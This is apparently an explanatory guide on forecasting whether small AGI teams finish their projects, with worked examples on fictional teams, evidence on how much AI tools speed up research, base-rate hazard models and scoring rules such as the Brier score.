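The forecast also needs a deadline for the funding. For Aigo to finish by the end of 2029 on the slower version of Voss's schedule, all 50 people have to start by the end of 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives that a 20% chance, and puts the chance of finishing by the end of 2029 at 10% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of finishing by then is 2.8%. If the forecaster believed Voss completely and was certain that a team funded in time would finish, the overall chance would still be only about 21%.

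If each new person costs $200,000 a year, hiring 50 people for two years would cost $20 million, less than a thousandth of the $23 billion in total that 29 new AI laboratories had raised by 2026. Voss was looking for a strategic partner around the start of that year. The forecast should fall if well-informed investors tested his system and declined, but their absence is only weak evidence about the design if they never looked at it.

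Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake, by multiplying the chance of funding by the chance of success as if the two were unrelated. Suppose 7% of designs work, and careful investors fund 60% of the designs that work and 20% of those that don't. About 23% of teams get money. Multiplying 23% by 7% suggests that 1.6% of teams have both funding and a working design, but the true share is 60% of 7%, or 4.2%. Forecasters therefore need to base the chance of finishing if funded on the kind of teams that careful investors would choose. Where investors mainly back famous founders, this correction mostly disappears.

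### Whether AI tools shorten the work

A founder who can't hire 50 people may hope that AI agents will do the work instead. Evidence on how much AI speeds up programming goes out of date quickly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes two trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

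That result is now out of date. METR recruited 57 developers for a second trial, which began in August 2025, and ten of them had taken part in the first. With AI, these ten took an estimated 18% less time to finish tasks, and the newcomers 4% less, but the range of uncertainty for both estimates included a small slowdown.

The real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR thinks the developers had probably become faster since early 2025, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

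More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's analysis of contributions to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The upward trend is clear, but the figure is less reliable than one from a timed trial because AI models estimated the hours.

The strongest evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to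 AI, mostly through AI assisting people.

Anthropic's staff thought AI helped them far more than that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company as a whole became about twice as fast. A founder who says AI has made everyone on the team ten times faster may be sincere, but an outsider should expect a much smaller effect on the finish date.

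OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

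Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its research in October, although AI wrote over 75% of its production code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) explains that the report drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and that people still had to correct about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model improvement rose about 30% faster after 1 April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the company was progressing faster because AI was helping to develop new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Either the effect grew over the autumn or the October survey did not capture all of it.

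A small team should probably expect less than Anthropic's doubling. Anthropic made its fastest progress with unreleased models, and a small team has far less computing power to test what its agents produce. If the team has no measurements of its own, dividing the remaining time by 1.2 to 1.5 seems reasonable for work that is mainly building known parts.

### The price of working like OpenAI

AI help on this scale is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. At that rate, a team of 12 would spend $7.2 million over a year of 250 working days, enough to pay 36 of the 50 people Voss wants at $200,000 each. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used the most AI each used at least $23,000 a day, or at least $69 million a year for a team of 12.

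*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey that asked 101 OpenAI researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By the staffing answer, a team of 12 with agents would be worth about the same as a team of 20 without them (12 ÷ 0.6). This is a useful check on claims of tenfold gains, though it also relies on people's own impressions.

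Adding agents requires less coordination between people than adding staff. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. At that rate, 12 researchers would have the equivalent of 68 agents working eight hours a day, while the number of pairs of people who might need to coordinate would stay at 66. But people still have to check the agents' work, and 12 researchers can check only a limited amount.

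### Faster coding and faster discovery

How much agents help depends on how much of the job is programming. If coding takes a share *c* of the schedule and becomes *s* times as fast, the new schedule is this fraction of the old one:

remaining fraction = (1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *s*

Brooks scheduled a third of a software project's time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. With that split, coding ten times as fast shortens a 24-month project only to about 20 months. If AI also doubles the speed of testing, the project takes a little over 14 months. A reader of an analysis by Kwa similarly argued that faster coding can at most double research output at Anthropic if work other than coding takes half the time and nothing can replace it.

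Brooks warned that even his generous allowance for planning left no time for research into totally new techniques, and a small AGI team may need a lot of it. Suppose Larch, the invented team, still has to discover how to make its system learn unaided. Each idea takes a month to program and three months to teach and test, and one idea in 40 works.

| What AI changes | Time per idea | Ideas tried, on average | Total time, on average |
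|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months | 40 | 13 years |
| Programming is ten times as fast | 3.1 months | 40 | 10 years |
| One idea in 20 works, because AI helps to choose them | 4 months | 20 | 7 years |

Helping Larch to choose better ideas would save twice as much time as making its programmers ten times faster. So far, AI has helped less with choosing ideas than with programming. OpenAI's specialists said that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people, although one who works on the early stage of training said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said people still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

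AI can build software cheaply when the design is already known. In May 2026 Google showed its coding product building an operating system for less than $1,000, according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Teams of engineers used to need months for that, but they had decades of earlier operating systems to learn from.

This is a way to test Voss's claim that his project is past the research stage. If the remaining work is engineering that he can already divide into clear tasks, agents should be able to do a good part of it, and he should need far fewer than 50 people by now. If he still needs all 50, he should be able to explain which tasks the agents fail at. If they fail because nobody yet knows how to do those tasks, the project is still doing research.

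Half of Aigo's staff write lessons and tests for the system. Public AI models could draft many of those lessons and tests, so Aigo may gain more from these models than a team whose staff mostly write code.

### When competitors pull ahead

Brooks thought a manager could safely choose fewer people and more months, and the only risk was "product obsolescence". That risk is serious for an AGI team because the large companies improve their models every few months. The Rundown AI points out that these companies can also use new models internally before anyone else gets them.

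As public models get stronger, a small team can lose customers to them, and investors may doubt that they need a second route to AGI. Even experimental teams inside the large companies face this pressure. Criddle (2026) reports in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff left as a result. A small team can benefit from such departures by hiring these people, if it can afford them. Investors will also still fund alternatives, as the billions raised by new laboratories show, though mostly those with well-known founders.

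The same public models can speed a team up. Voss plans to use existing technology for better vision, for connections to other software and for acquiring knowledge. Others have largely built these parts already. But if a rented model supplied the central part, the project would become a product built on someone else's AI.

The table shows how these effects combine for a company, starting from base rates of a 0.5% chance of completion and a 6.5% chance of exit per year.

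| Effect of competitors | Completion per year | Exit per year | Chance of ever finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 6.5% | 7% |
| They double the exit rate | 0.5% | 13% | 4% |
| Their tools double the completion rate | 1% | 6.5% | 13% |
| Both | 1% | 13% | 7% |

If competitors double both rates, the team's chance of ever finishing stays the same, but the outcome comes in about half the time. A forecaster who counts only the faster tools, as a founder is likely to, would nearly double the estimated chance of finishing.

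A rival could also build AGI first. The small team could carry on and pass its own test later, but its investors would have much less reason to wait. The chance of a rival finishing first depends on when the field is forecast to build AGI and how long the team needs. A founder who tells investors that AGI is close for the whole field therefore implies that a ten-year project will probably lose. Aigo's present staff might finish in 2036. On the expert panel's figures from spring 2026, the chance that anyone will have built AGI by then is less than 20%. On Ben Goertzel's best guess of 2027–28, Aigo would almost certainly be too late.

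### Whether language models leave a route open

Founders with a different design argue that language models alone won't lead to AGI. Voss says an AGI system must check new knowledge and add it to what it knows while it is running, and that language models "inherently lack" the abilities needed to do this. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel and his colleagues similarly predict that human-level AGI "will defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", including anything centred on current language models. If they are right, the large companies could spend enormous sums without reaching AGI, and a small team could still build it first.

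Their description of the weakness was fair when they made it, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI's shift of resources towards ChatGPT also suggests that commercial pressure can keep a large company on its existing path longer than the science justifies.

But the large companies are working on the same weakness. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, listed "improving memory" among his main research areas, according to Turing Post. He described Google's Gemini model as a key component of an eventual AGI system, alongside others such as world models, which predict how an environment will change. So if language models aren't enough by themselves, DeepMind can try to add what they lack, with far more people and computers than a small team has. Richard Sutton's Oak Lab is working on continual learning too.

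The founders' argument that language models will fail to reach AGI also doesn't show that Voss's or Goertzel's design will succeed, since language models and these designs may be missing the same idea. A forecaster who is sure that language models will stall should lower only the chance that Aigo is overtaken. Forecasters need tests of Aigo's system to estimate the chance that it will learn like an adult.

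Voss also needs rivals to remain poor at continual learning until about two years after he has hired 50 people, or for most of a decade if he doesn't hire them. A forecaster should put a date on that assumption and check it whenever a large company releases a model that is supposed to remember what users teach it.

### How small projects stop

Most small projects will close or be sold before they finish an AGI system. Some founders sell, as Vicarious's did to Google. A sale can save the staff's jobs and some of their ideas, but the buyer decides what they work on. More money does not remove the risk of a sale, because a team that attracts investors will often attract buyers too.

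A commercial turn is harder to see from outside, since the company still exists and may be doing well. Voss saw the danger of hand-written rules long before his latest return to AGI. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, he explained that they are always the quicker and cheaper way to get good results. He also said that near-human AI might become commercially useful in 18 months or three years. He had set up a separate company, AGI Innovations, and planned to fund its research from the phone-answering business. Despite this separation, he turned from AGI to commercial work again after 2019.

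An outsider can check job advertisements and product announcements for signs that a team is shifting to commercial work. If a team that promised a general learner starts hiring people to set it up for call centres, the forecaster should ask how many staff still work on AGI. If a team of 12 moves nine people to customer work, the remaining three would need 31 years to complete 93 person-years of work.

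A project that depends on one person can also end when that person can no longer work on it. Douglas Lenat led Cyc for almost four decades until he died in 2023. If a founder has a 2% chance per year of dying or becoming too ill to work, the chance is about 4% over two years and 18% over ten. Not every such loss ends a project, but the higher chance of one is another disadvantage of the slower schedule. A named successor who already understands the whole design would reduce the risk to the project.

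Teams seldom announce that their approach has failed, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did in 2020. MIRI is an AI safety organisation that had once planned to build its own AI, when it was called the Singularity Institute. In 2017 it started a mostly secret research programme to find new foundations for AI that people could safely direct. The programme was safety research, not an attempt to finish an AGI system, but it was the same kind of bet by a small team on replacing the standard methods of machine learning.

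In December 2019 MIRI said that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause of the failure was the way they had carried out the project, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. An outsider is unlikely to identify the cause if the people running the project could not do so with full access to the work.

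MIRI ended its project partly because the team felt it was moving too slowly, given how soon others might build AGI. Lack of money was not the reason. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about what a team of 12 would spend on a year of AI at the OpenAI median, and had enough support from donors to skip its winter fundraiser. Competitors can therefore lead a team to end a project that still has money, staff and a theory that some of its members believe in.

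Some of the researchers left, some moved to other work, and a few stayed to try to rescue the original ideas. MIRI carried on, so anyone who had forecast only that the organisation would survive would have been right but would not have predicted the end of the programme.

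## Making the forecast: a worked example

Alder is a fictional team of twelve that has worked on its own AGI design for six years. When the work began in December 2020, the founder promised a finished system by the end of 2024. In December 2023 the founder moved the date to the end of 2026, and has now moved it again, to the end of 2028. The team says its private tests are going well but does not show anyone the results. It has enough money to last 18 months, until June 2028.

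A forecaster who looks at Alder on 5 December 2026 starts with a definition:

> Alder has finished when an independent examiner publishes a result showing that one version of its system, without human help or another organisation's AI model, did at least four of five randomly chosen remote jobs as well as the median experienced worker.

A full question would add the rules written for Larch, including that closing the company or refusing the test counts as "no".

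### The starting forecast

The survey of AGI projects gave rates of roughly 0.5% a year for completion and 7% a year for exit. If both stay constant, the chance that Alder finishes within *T* years is:

P(*T*) = *c* ÷ (*c* + *x*) × (1 − e^(−(*c* + *x*)*T*))

Here *c* is the completion hazard (0.005), *x* is the exit hazard (0.07), and e is a constant, about 2.718. The term e^(−(*c* + *x*)*T*) is the chance that the project is still going after *T* years, so 1 minus that term is the chance that it has ended, by completion or exit. The share of endings that are completions is *c* ÷ (*c* + *x*), which is 0.005 ÷ 0.075, or one in 15.

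The chance that Alder is still going after ten years is e^(−0.75), or 47%. That leaves a 53% chance that it has ended, and a fifteenth of 53% is 3.5%.

| By the end of | Finished | Exited | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.9% | 13% | 86% |
| 5 years | 2.1% | 29% | 69% |
| 10 years | 3.5% | 49% | 47% |
| Eventually | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0% |

Greene (2020), in *Estimation of ascertainment bias and its effect on power in clinical trials*, derives the same formula for trials in which patients may die before reaching the outcome under study. Greene also shows that the two kinds of event occur in the ratio of their rates, so for projects like Alder, exits should outnumber completions by 14 to 1 over any period. A forecaster who finds that ratio implausible should change the rates before considering anything specific to Alder.

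Real rates vary with a project's age. *Average Cause-Specific Hazard* (Nabi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, which multiplies the event's rate at each moment by the share of cases still going and adds up the results. A rate that rises late therefore adds little, because few projects remain by then. In the paper's simulations, when the event became more likely over time and some people dropped out of the study early, the usual count of events per year, which assumes a constant rate, came out about 4% too low. That error would hardly matter for Alder, because the estimate of its completion rate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

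### Adjusting for what is known about Alder

The forecaster can multiply *c* by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This works because the odds that Alder ever finishes are *c* to *x*, or 1 to 14, so doubling *c* doubles the odds. The ratios below are judgements, like the earlier ones for signs of progress and delays.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Reason | *c* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
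| Starting rate | | | 0.50% |
| Six years without a public result | 0.97 | Sound and unsound designs are both usually silent for this long | 0.49% |
| Date moved twice without a clear cause | 0.5 | Teams that will fail do this about twice as often | 0.24% |
| Good results reported from private tests | 1.1 | Most founders would report them either way | 0.27% |
| Founder says two years remain | 1 | This was part of the latest delay, which already counts | 0.27% |

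The two delays share one multiplier because they probably have the same cause. If Alder lacks an idea it needs, the founder will keep moving the date until somebody has that idea, so each later delay adds little evidence. Counting the delays separately would multiply *c* by 0.25 and cut it to 0.13%. The silence and the delays also overlap as evidence, since a team that misses its dates usually has less to show.

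The money affects the exit rate instead. Suppose there is a 30% chance, on top of the ordinary 7% a year, that Alder finds no new funding and closes in June 2028. That would cut its chance of finishing after that date by 30%, without changing its chance of finishing earlier. With *c* at 0.27%, the formula gives 0.38% for the first 18 months and 1.92% for ten years, so 1.54 percentage points of the ten-year chance fall after June 2028. Multiplying those by 0.7 and adding the 0.38% gives a ten-year chance of about 1.5%.

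The adjusted forecast is 0.5% within two years, 0.9% within five, 1.5% within ten and 2.7% ever.

### If outside testers confirm a strong result

Now suppose that in spring 2027 independent testers give Alder's system a set of unfamiliar tasks, and it learns them almost as quickly as people do, using only the team's own design. A milestone that needed a new idea and was confirmed by an examiner had a ratio of 3, and a good score on a fresh public test had a ratio of 5. This single event fits both descriptions, so the forecaster might use 4, but certainly not 3 × 5.

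The forecaster applies the factor of 4 to the starting rate of 0.5% rather than to 0.27%. The silence, the delays and the private results were only indirect signs of how good the system was, and the testers have now measured it. Investors would probably pay for more work after such a result, so the forecaster also removes the 30% chance of closing in June 2028. The completion hazard becomes 2% a year and the exit hazard stays at 7%.

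| Forecast | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Adjusted for Alder | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| After a confirmed result | 3.7% | 8% | 13% | 22% |

Even then, Alder would be more than three times as likely to exit as to finish.

Few of the results that small companies announce would deserve a multiplier of 4. In November 2026 the Swedish company Unizen AI reported a score of 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks, which beat all 18 combinations of AI models and agents in the benchmark's own paper. But the company ran the test itself, describes the result as non-official, and used models it had built for each task. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every score, which can show that nobody altered the scores but not that the system could learn a new task.

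Poetiq (2026), a six-person company, has a better result, but for a different kind of product. One of its investors said it topped ARC-AGI within six months of launching. Its software works on top of other companies' language models, so Poetiq could not finish under Alder's definition. Its result still shows that a very small team can get a public result quickly, which makes Alder's reliance on private tests look more like a choice.

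### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the adjusted forecast at a time.

| Change | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Exit rate of 3.5% a year | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Exit rate of 14% a year | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| New funding is certain | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| The two delays count separately | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Starting completion rate of 0.2% a year | 0.2% | 0.6% |
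| Starting completion rate of 1.6% a year | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Outside testers confirm a strong result | 3.7% | 13% |
| "Finished" means that the founder announces AGI | 13% | 32% |

The exit rate makes little difference within two years because most teams last that long. The starting completion rate matters much more, and it is the number forecasters know least about. The 0.2% rate is close to what Davidson's more cautious starting point implied, and 1.6% is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the survey.

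Changing the definition has the largest effect, multiplying the two-year forecast by more than 25. The last row uses a completion hazard of 8% a year, which roughly matches the 21% chance that Larch's founder would announce AGI within three years.

One small company has already finished in this looser sense. Integral AI, a Tokyo firm led by a former Google employee, announced what its chief executive called an "AGI-capable model, still in its infancy", according to Blaze Media's *NO HANDS*. The company required the system to learn new skills by itself in unfamiliar areas, to do so safely and reliably, and to use about as much energy as a person learning the same skill. It then ran its own tests and said that the system had passed. TechRider's *Japonia a dezvoltat primul sistem AGI cu raționament la nivel uman* pointed out that the claim still lacked independent validation. The announcement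 would therefore have proved wrong a forecast that the company would not announce AGI, but not a forecast that it would not have a published pass from outside testers.

Definitions can also shift within one company. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* notes that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", while Greg Brockman described it in September as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". An examiner could at least try to test a system against the charter's definition.

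A public test score is easier to settle but may not stay meaningful for long. In spring 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and the test's creator, François Chollet, said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. If Alder's founder had promised in April to "beat the best model on ARC-AGI-3", a score of 5% would have been enough that month but far too low by September.

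### What would have to be true for the founder to be right

If the founder's date of the end of 2028 means even odds of finishing by then, the completion hazard has to be about 38% a year, roughly 75 times the starting rate. Three independent results as strong as the one above would multiply the starting rate by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and raise the two-year chance to 44%. Alder would need slightly more than three such results to reach even odds, and it has none that outsiders can check.

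The schedule would also have to stop slipping. The estimated time remaining has fallen from four years to three to two over six years, or by four months per year. At that rate it would reach zero at the end of 2032. The founder could still be right if the remaining work were mainly assembly and testing, as it was for the Webb telescope by 2018. In that case the team should be able to list the remaining tasks and show that it has stopped adding new ones.

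Money is a separate obstacle. If the examiner needs four months, as in Larch's question, Alder must hand over its system by the end of August 2028, two months after its money runs out. Alder's chance of surviving until the end of 2028 is about 0.7 × 0.87, or 61%. A founder who is certain that the design works, but knows the team will need all the remaining time, should still give a probability of only about 60%.

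The founder may know something that justifies much more confidence than an outsider's 0.5%. But averaging the founder's estimate with the outsider's would give roughly 25–30%, which neither side's evidence supports. An investor would learn more by offering to pay for a week of outside testing. A founder whose system is close to completion has a lot to gain from accepting.

### Keeping the forecast up to date

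Forecasts about distant events are often too vague for anyone to judge later, as Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found when it examined past ones. A forecaster should therefore write down the question, the probabilities and the reasons on the day of the forecast, and never overwrite them. The entry for Alder might read:

> As of 5 December 2026, the chance that Alder finishes, under the one-sentence definition above, is 0.5% by 5 December 2028, 0.9% by 5 December 2031 and 1.5% by 5 December 2036. The chance that it never finishes is 97.3%. These figures assume a completion rate of 0.27% a year, an exit rate of 7% a year and an additional 30% chance of closing in June 2028. The main reasons for the forecast are the base rate and two unexplained delays. The next review is on 5 June 2027.

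AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies, asked trained forecasters to record which parts of their training they had used for each prediction. Listing the reasons for the Alder forecast similarly lets the forecaster see, if it turns out badly, whether the base rate or a multiplier was wrong.

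Data from the same project support regular reviews. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. On average, superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and revised by 11 percentage points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the main group. Small revisions were partly a sign that the first forecast had been good, so an outsider can't improve a poor first forecast just by revising it in small steps. Atanasov and colleagues calculated that slightly larger revisions would have made the forecasters a little more accurate overall.

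Half of those questions lasted less than three months, so a review every six months is probably enough for Alder. Forecasters who often re-entered their old number tended to be slightly less accurate. With a fixed deadline, the old number is also usually wrong. If nothing has happened by June 2027, Alder will have 18 months left instead of two years, and its chance of finishing by December 2028 will have fallen from 0.47% to 0.35%. Leaving the forecast at 0.47% would mean becoming more optimistic without a reason.

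Some events should prompt a revision straight away. The forecaster can decide most of the response in advance, before excitement or disappointment affects it.

| Event | Revision |
|---|---|
| Alder raises enough money for several more years | Remove the 30% chance of closing in June 2028 |
| Outside testers confirm a strong result | Set completion at 2% a year and remove the 30% |
| The founder announces a third unexplained delay | Multiply the completion rate by 0.8, since the first two made another likely |
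| The founder leaves | Double the exit rate unless a successor knows the whole design |
| The team rewrites the system | Start a new chart of dates |
| Alder closes, or a buyer ends the AGI work | Set the forecast to zero and score it |

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives the usual formula:

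score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If Alder has not finished by December 2028, the forecast of 0.5% scores (0.005 − 0)², or 0.000025. A founder who had said 90% would score 0.81.

| Forecast for Alder by December 2028 | Score if it does not finish | Score if it finishes |
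|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.990 |
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.922 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

This one result can show that 90% was a poor forecast, but it does little to distinguish 0.5% from 4%, because those forecasts gave Alder a 99.5% and a 96% chance of not finishing. The difference would be easier to see across a hundred similar teams, where the first forecast implies an average of 0.5 completions and the second implies four.

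The Brier score can also reward a forecaster for ruling out something that happens fairly often. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. The 0% forecast has the better average score, 0.100 against 0.1125. The logarithmic score avoids this problem, and recording it alongside the Brier score takes no extra work. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that giving zero probability to an event that happens scores minus infinity. If Alder finished, a forecast of 0.5% would score −5.3, which is very bad but finite.

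People may also judge forecasters only after a surprising success. If Alder finished in 2028, reporters would look for whoever had predicted it and would probably ignore that person's predictions about twenty teams that closed. If only extreme outcomes count, the best strategy is to predict disaster or triumph every time. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2015) discuss this problem, the "forecaster's dilemma", using forecasts of economic growth and inflation.

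### Learning from milestones across several teams

To test their method, a forecaster needs questions that resolve sooner and come out "yes" more often. Tracking four milestones a year for each of ten small teams would give 40 results by the end of the first year. If the first three forecasts were 70%, 40% and 10%, and only the first milestone was reached, the average Brier score would be (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or 0.087.

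Even 40 results leave a lot to luck. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions about events with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true chance. Over 400 questions, that falls to 2%. When two people's forecasts typically differ by ten points, he would want a gap of more than 0.02 between their average scores over 100 questions before concluding that one was better. He won his own department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 and attributed the win to luck. The comparison is fair only if both people answer the same questions, because everybody scores well on a set full of very unlikely events.

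The choice of milestones matters too. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the events that would change the interviewees' minds into 75 forecasting questions. They ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how likely an event is and how much it would change the long-range forecast. Among questions that settle by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. But only eight people supplied the ratings, and we won't know until 2030 whether they change their minds as they expected.

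For Alder, a simple version is to work out how far each answer would move the 2.7% chance of ever finishing. Suppose the team has an 80% chance of moving its code to new hardware by June. Success would raise the forecast to 2.8% and failure would lower it to 2.3%, an average move of 0.16 percentage points. A strong result from outside testers has perhaps a 5% chance, but it would raise the forecast to 22%, while no such result would lower it to 1.7%. The average move is about 1.9 points, so asking about the test result is roughly 12 times as informative as asking about the hardware move.

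This calculation can also expose a contradiction. If the forecaster thought Alder had a 20% chance of getting that result, and still thought the result would justify 22%, the present forecast would have to be at least 0.2 × 22%, or 4.4%. They would need to raise their present forecast of 2.7%, lower the 20%, or lower the 22%.

The list should still include hardware moves and similar building work, because forecasts about them can be checked soon and show whether the forecaster judges schedules well. But a good record on them is only weak evidence that the forecaster can predict discoveries. The forecaster should keep a separate score for milestones that need a new idea, even though ten small teams may take years to produce enough of them.
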